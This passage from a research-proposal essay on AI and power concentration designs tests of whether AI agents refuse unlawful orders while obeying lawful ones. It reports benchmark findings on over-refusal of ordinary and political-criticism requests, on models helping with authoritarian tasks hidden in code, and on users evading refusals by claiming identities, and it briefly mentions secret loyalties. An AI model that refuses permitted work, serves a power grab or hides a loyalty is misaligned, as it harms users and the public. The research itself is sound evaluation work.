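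The most important measurement is the size of the smallest group that can change the system. If a developer requires three managers to approve any retraining but lets one engineer edit the hidden instructions that the model receives with every request, the smallest group is one person. Researchers would find much of this information in contracts and company policies, and would interview staff to learn whether people follow the policies.

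The order that shut down Claude Fable 5 can be used to test the method. Researchers using only documents from before June 12, 2026 should be able to identify the Commerce Department as a body that could take the model away from customers. If they cannot, their map probably misses other hidden sources of control too.

The map would also show whether algorithmic injustice and AI catastrophe share a political target. If the same few companies and officials can change the systems used by benefits agencies and by armies, restraining them could help with both problems. If benefits agencies mostly buy simple programs from small vendors while armies depend on the largest AI developers, the claim is much weaker. Ordinary office software is a useful comparison because agencies and armies may already depend on the same suppliers for email and storage, and the thesis requires AI to add to this dependence.

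### Unlawful orders that serve one leader

Some legal scholars want AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for, a proposal described in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Hall tested a similar kind of refusal by giving five models 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. In March 2026, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. But all five usually complied when the purpose was visible only in the code they were editing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapted Hall's work into 96 requests on subjects such as election manipulation and military coups.

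Refusals are hard to interpret by themselves. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) found that 24 models refused 23.6% of requests to help the user take power from someone else. The rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society, which suggests that models respond to the scale of a power grab. But the models also refused 20.3% of sensitive requests that shifted nobody's power.

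Models can also refuse the people who resist a ruler. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that models routinely refuse to help users get around rules, even when the rules are unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models. They refused 34% of requests for political criticism of governments and leaders in restrictive countries and 14% in permissive ones. A model that refused every request would stop a coup plotter, but it would also be useless to his opponents.

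The test therefore needs pairs of orders that differ only in whether they are lawful. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* does this for company law, where editing a document may be routine until there is an investigation. In a political version, a president's aide could tell an AI agent in an election office to delay certifying a result. A court has approved the delay in one version and forbidden it in the other. The score is

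discrimination = refusal rate for unlawful orders − refusal rate for lawful orders

A model's score is the percentage of unlawful orders it refuses minus the percentage of lawful orders it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 85% of lawful ones scores 5 percentage points, while one that refuses 70% and 5% scores 65. Researchers should also include unlawful orders that do not help the leader, such as hiding a contractor's overspending, to check whether models treat attempts to gain power differently from other crimes.

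The tests should use realistic tasks. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, found that 17 models gave many authoritarian answers to questionnaires but far fewer on realistic tasks. A simple instruction from the operator made 15 of the 17 more authoritarian, so researchers should repeat each test with instructions that a leader's staff might write. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of military targeting should include the operators, the command structure and the speed of decisions as well as the model. The last stage of testing could therefore be an exercise in which officials and AI agents handle the orders together under time pressure.

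Researchers should give human officials the same orders as the AI agents, because the thesis is that replacing officials removes a check on the leader. If the agents refuse unlawful orders at least as often as the officials do, and obey lawful ones, that would be evidence against the thesis. It would not be conclusive, because a leader might be able to retrain the agents, so the map of who can change a model matters here too.

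### What to leave to other researchers

A research program centered on power should not try to cover every harm from AI. If software misreads X-rays equally often for everyone, and doctors can overrule it, its errors are a problem for medical researchers. Power becomes relevant if the hospital forbids doctors to overrule the software or patients can't find out why they were refused treatment. Fairness researchers would continue to measure error rates, and the program could use their results without repeating the work.

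Most technical research on misalignment, such as work on why training produces unintended goals and how to read a model's internal states, also falls outside this program. Knowing who controls a model doesn't tell researchers whether it will obey them. The main exception is research on detecting secret loyalties, which requires knowing both what a model is doing and who benefits.

### Access, money and participation

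Companies could refuse to take part in the warehouse study, and those that agree may treat workers unusually well, so the study could underestimate the harm elsewhere. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by using data that companies don't control. Workers can request their own records, as the Uber drivers did, and governments can refuse to buy software unless the vendor gives researchers access. Only four countries adopted the EU's Platform Work Directive on time, so researchers could also follow app workers in early and late countries and compare them without any platform's permission, although the early countries may differ in other ways.

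Funders also have power, because they can decide which questions get answered even though nobody elected them. For example, Longview supports more computing power in democracies and assumes that this will reduce concentration of power, which researchers ought to test. Money from critics of the industry has the same problem. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a fund, backed by ten philanthropic organizations, that gave $500,000 each to AI Now and to DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

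The best reply is to take money from funders who disagree and, before collecting data, to publish the predictions, the methods and which results would count against the thesis. Funders should not be able to stop publication. Longview already has a useful rule that companies receiving its grants must normally release their results to the public before using them internally or commercially.

The people under study also need a say in the research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, in which affected people help shape the research, were almost entirely absent from AI safety papers. Warehouse workers might care more about predictable hours than about grievances, and researchers who didn't ask them would measure the wrong thing. The workers could choose some of the outcomes to measure before the rollout and decide who may see their individual records, while independent researchers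 assign the sites and analyze the results. Longview prefers useful outputs within months, and this would take longer. The Humanity AI fund is more willing to pay for participation, with $3 million for a project led by the research group Data & Society on how communities can influence AI.

### When findings help people who want control

An employer could use the warehouse study to learn which software weakens workers most. A would-be autocrat could use the count of state functions to find the few officials who could still obstruct him. Martorell and colleagues warn that users could exploit their results by claiming the identity a model refuses least often. Longview cautions that tools for protecting models from secret loyalties could help a state control how companies train those models.

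Keeping everything secret would be worse, because employers and rulers can often study their own systems while workers and courts cannot. But researchers don't have to publish every detail. They could report, for example, that the number of people needed for a state function fell from 40 to six, without naming the six posts. They could give developers the exact prompts that defeated a model and keep some test questions private. They could share the warehouse results with a workers' organization at the same time as the employer, so that the organization can use them in the next negotiation.
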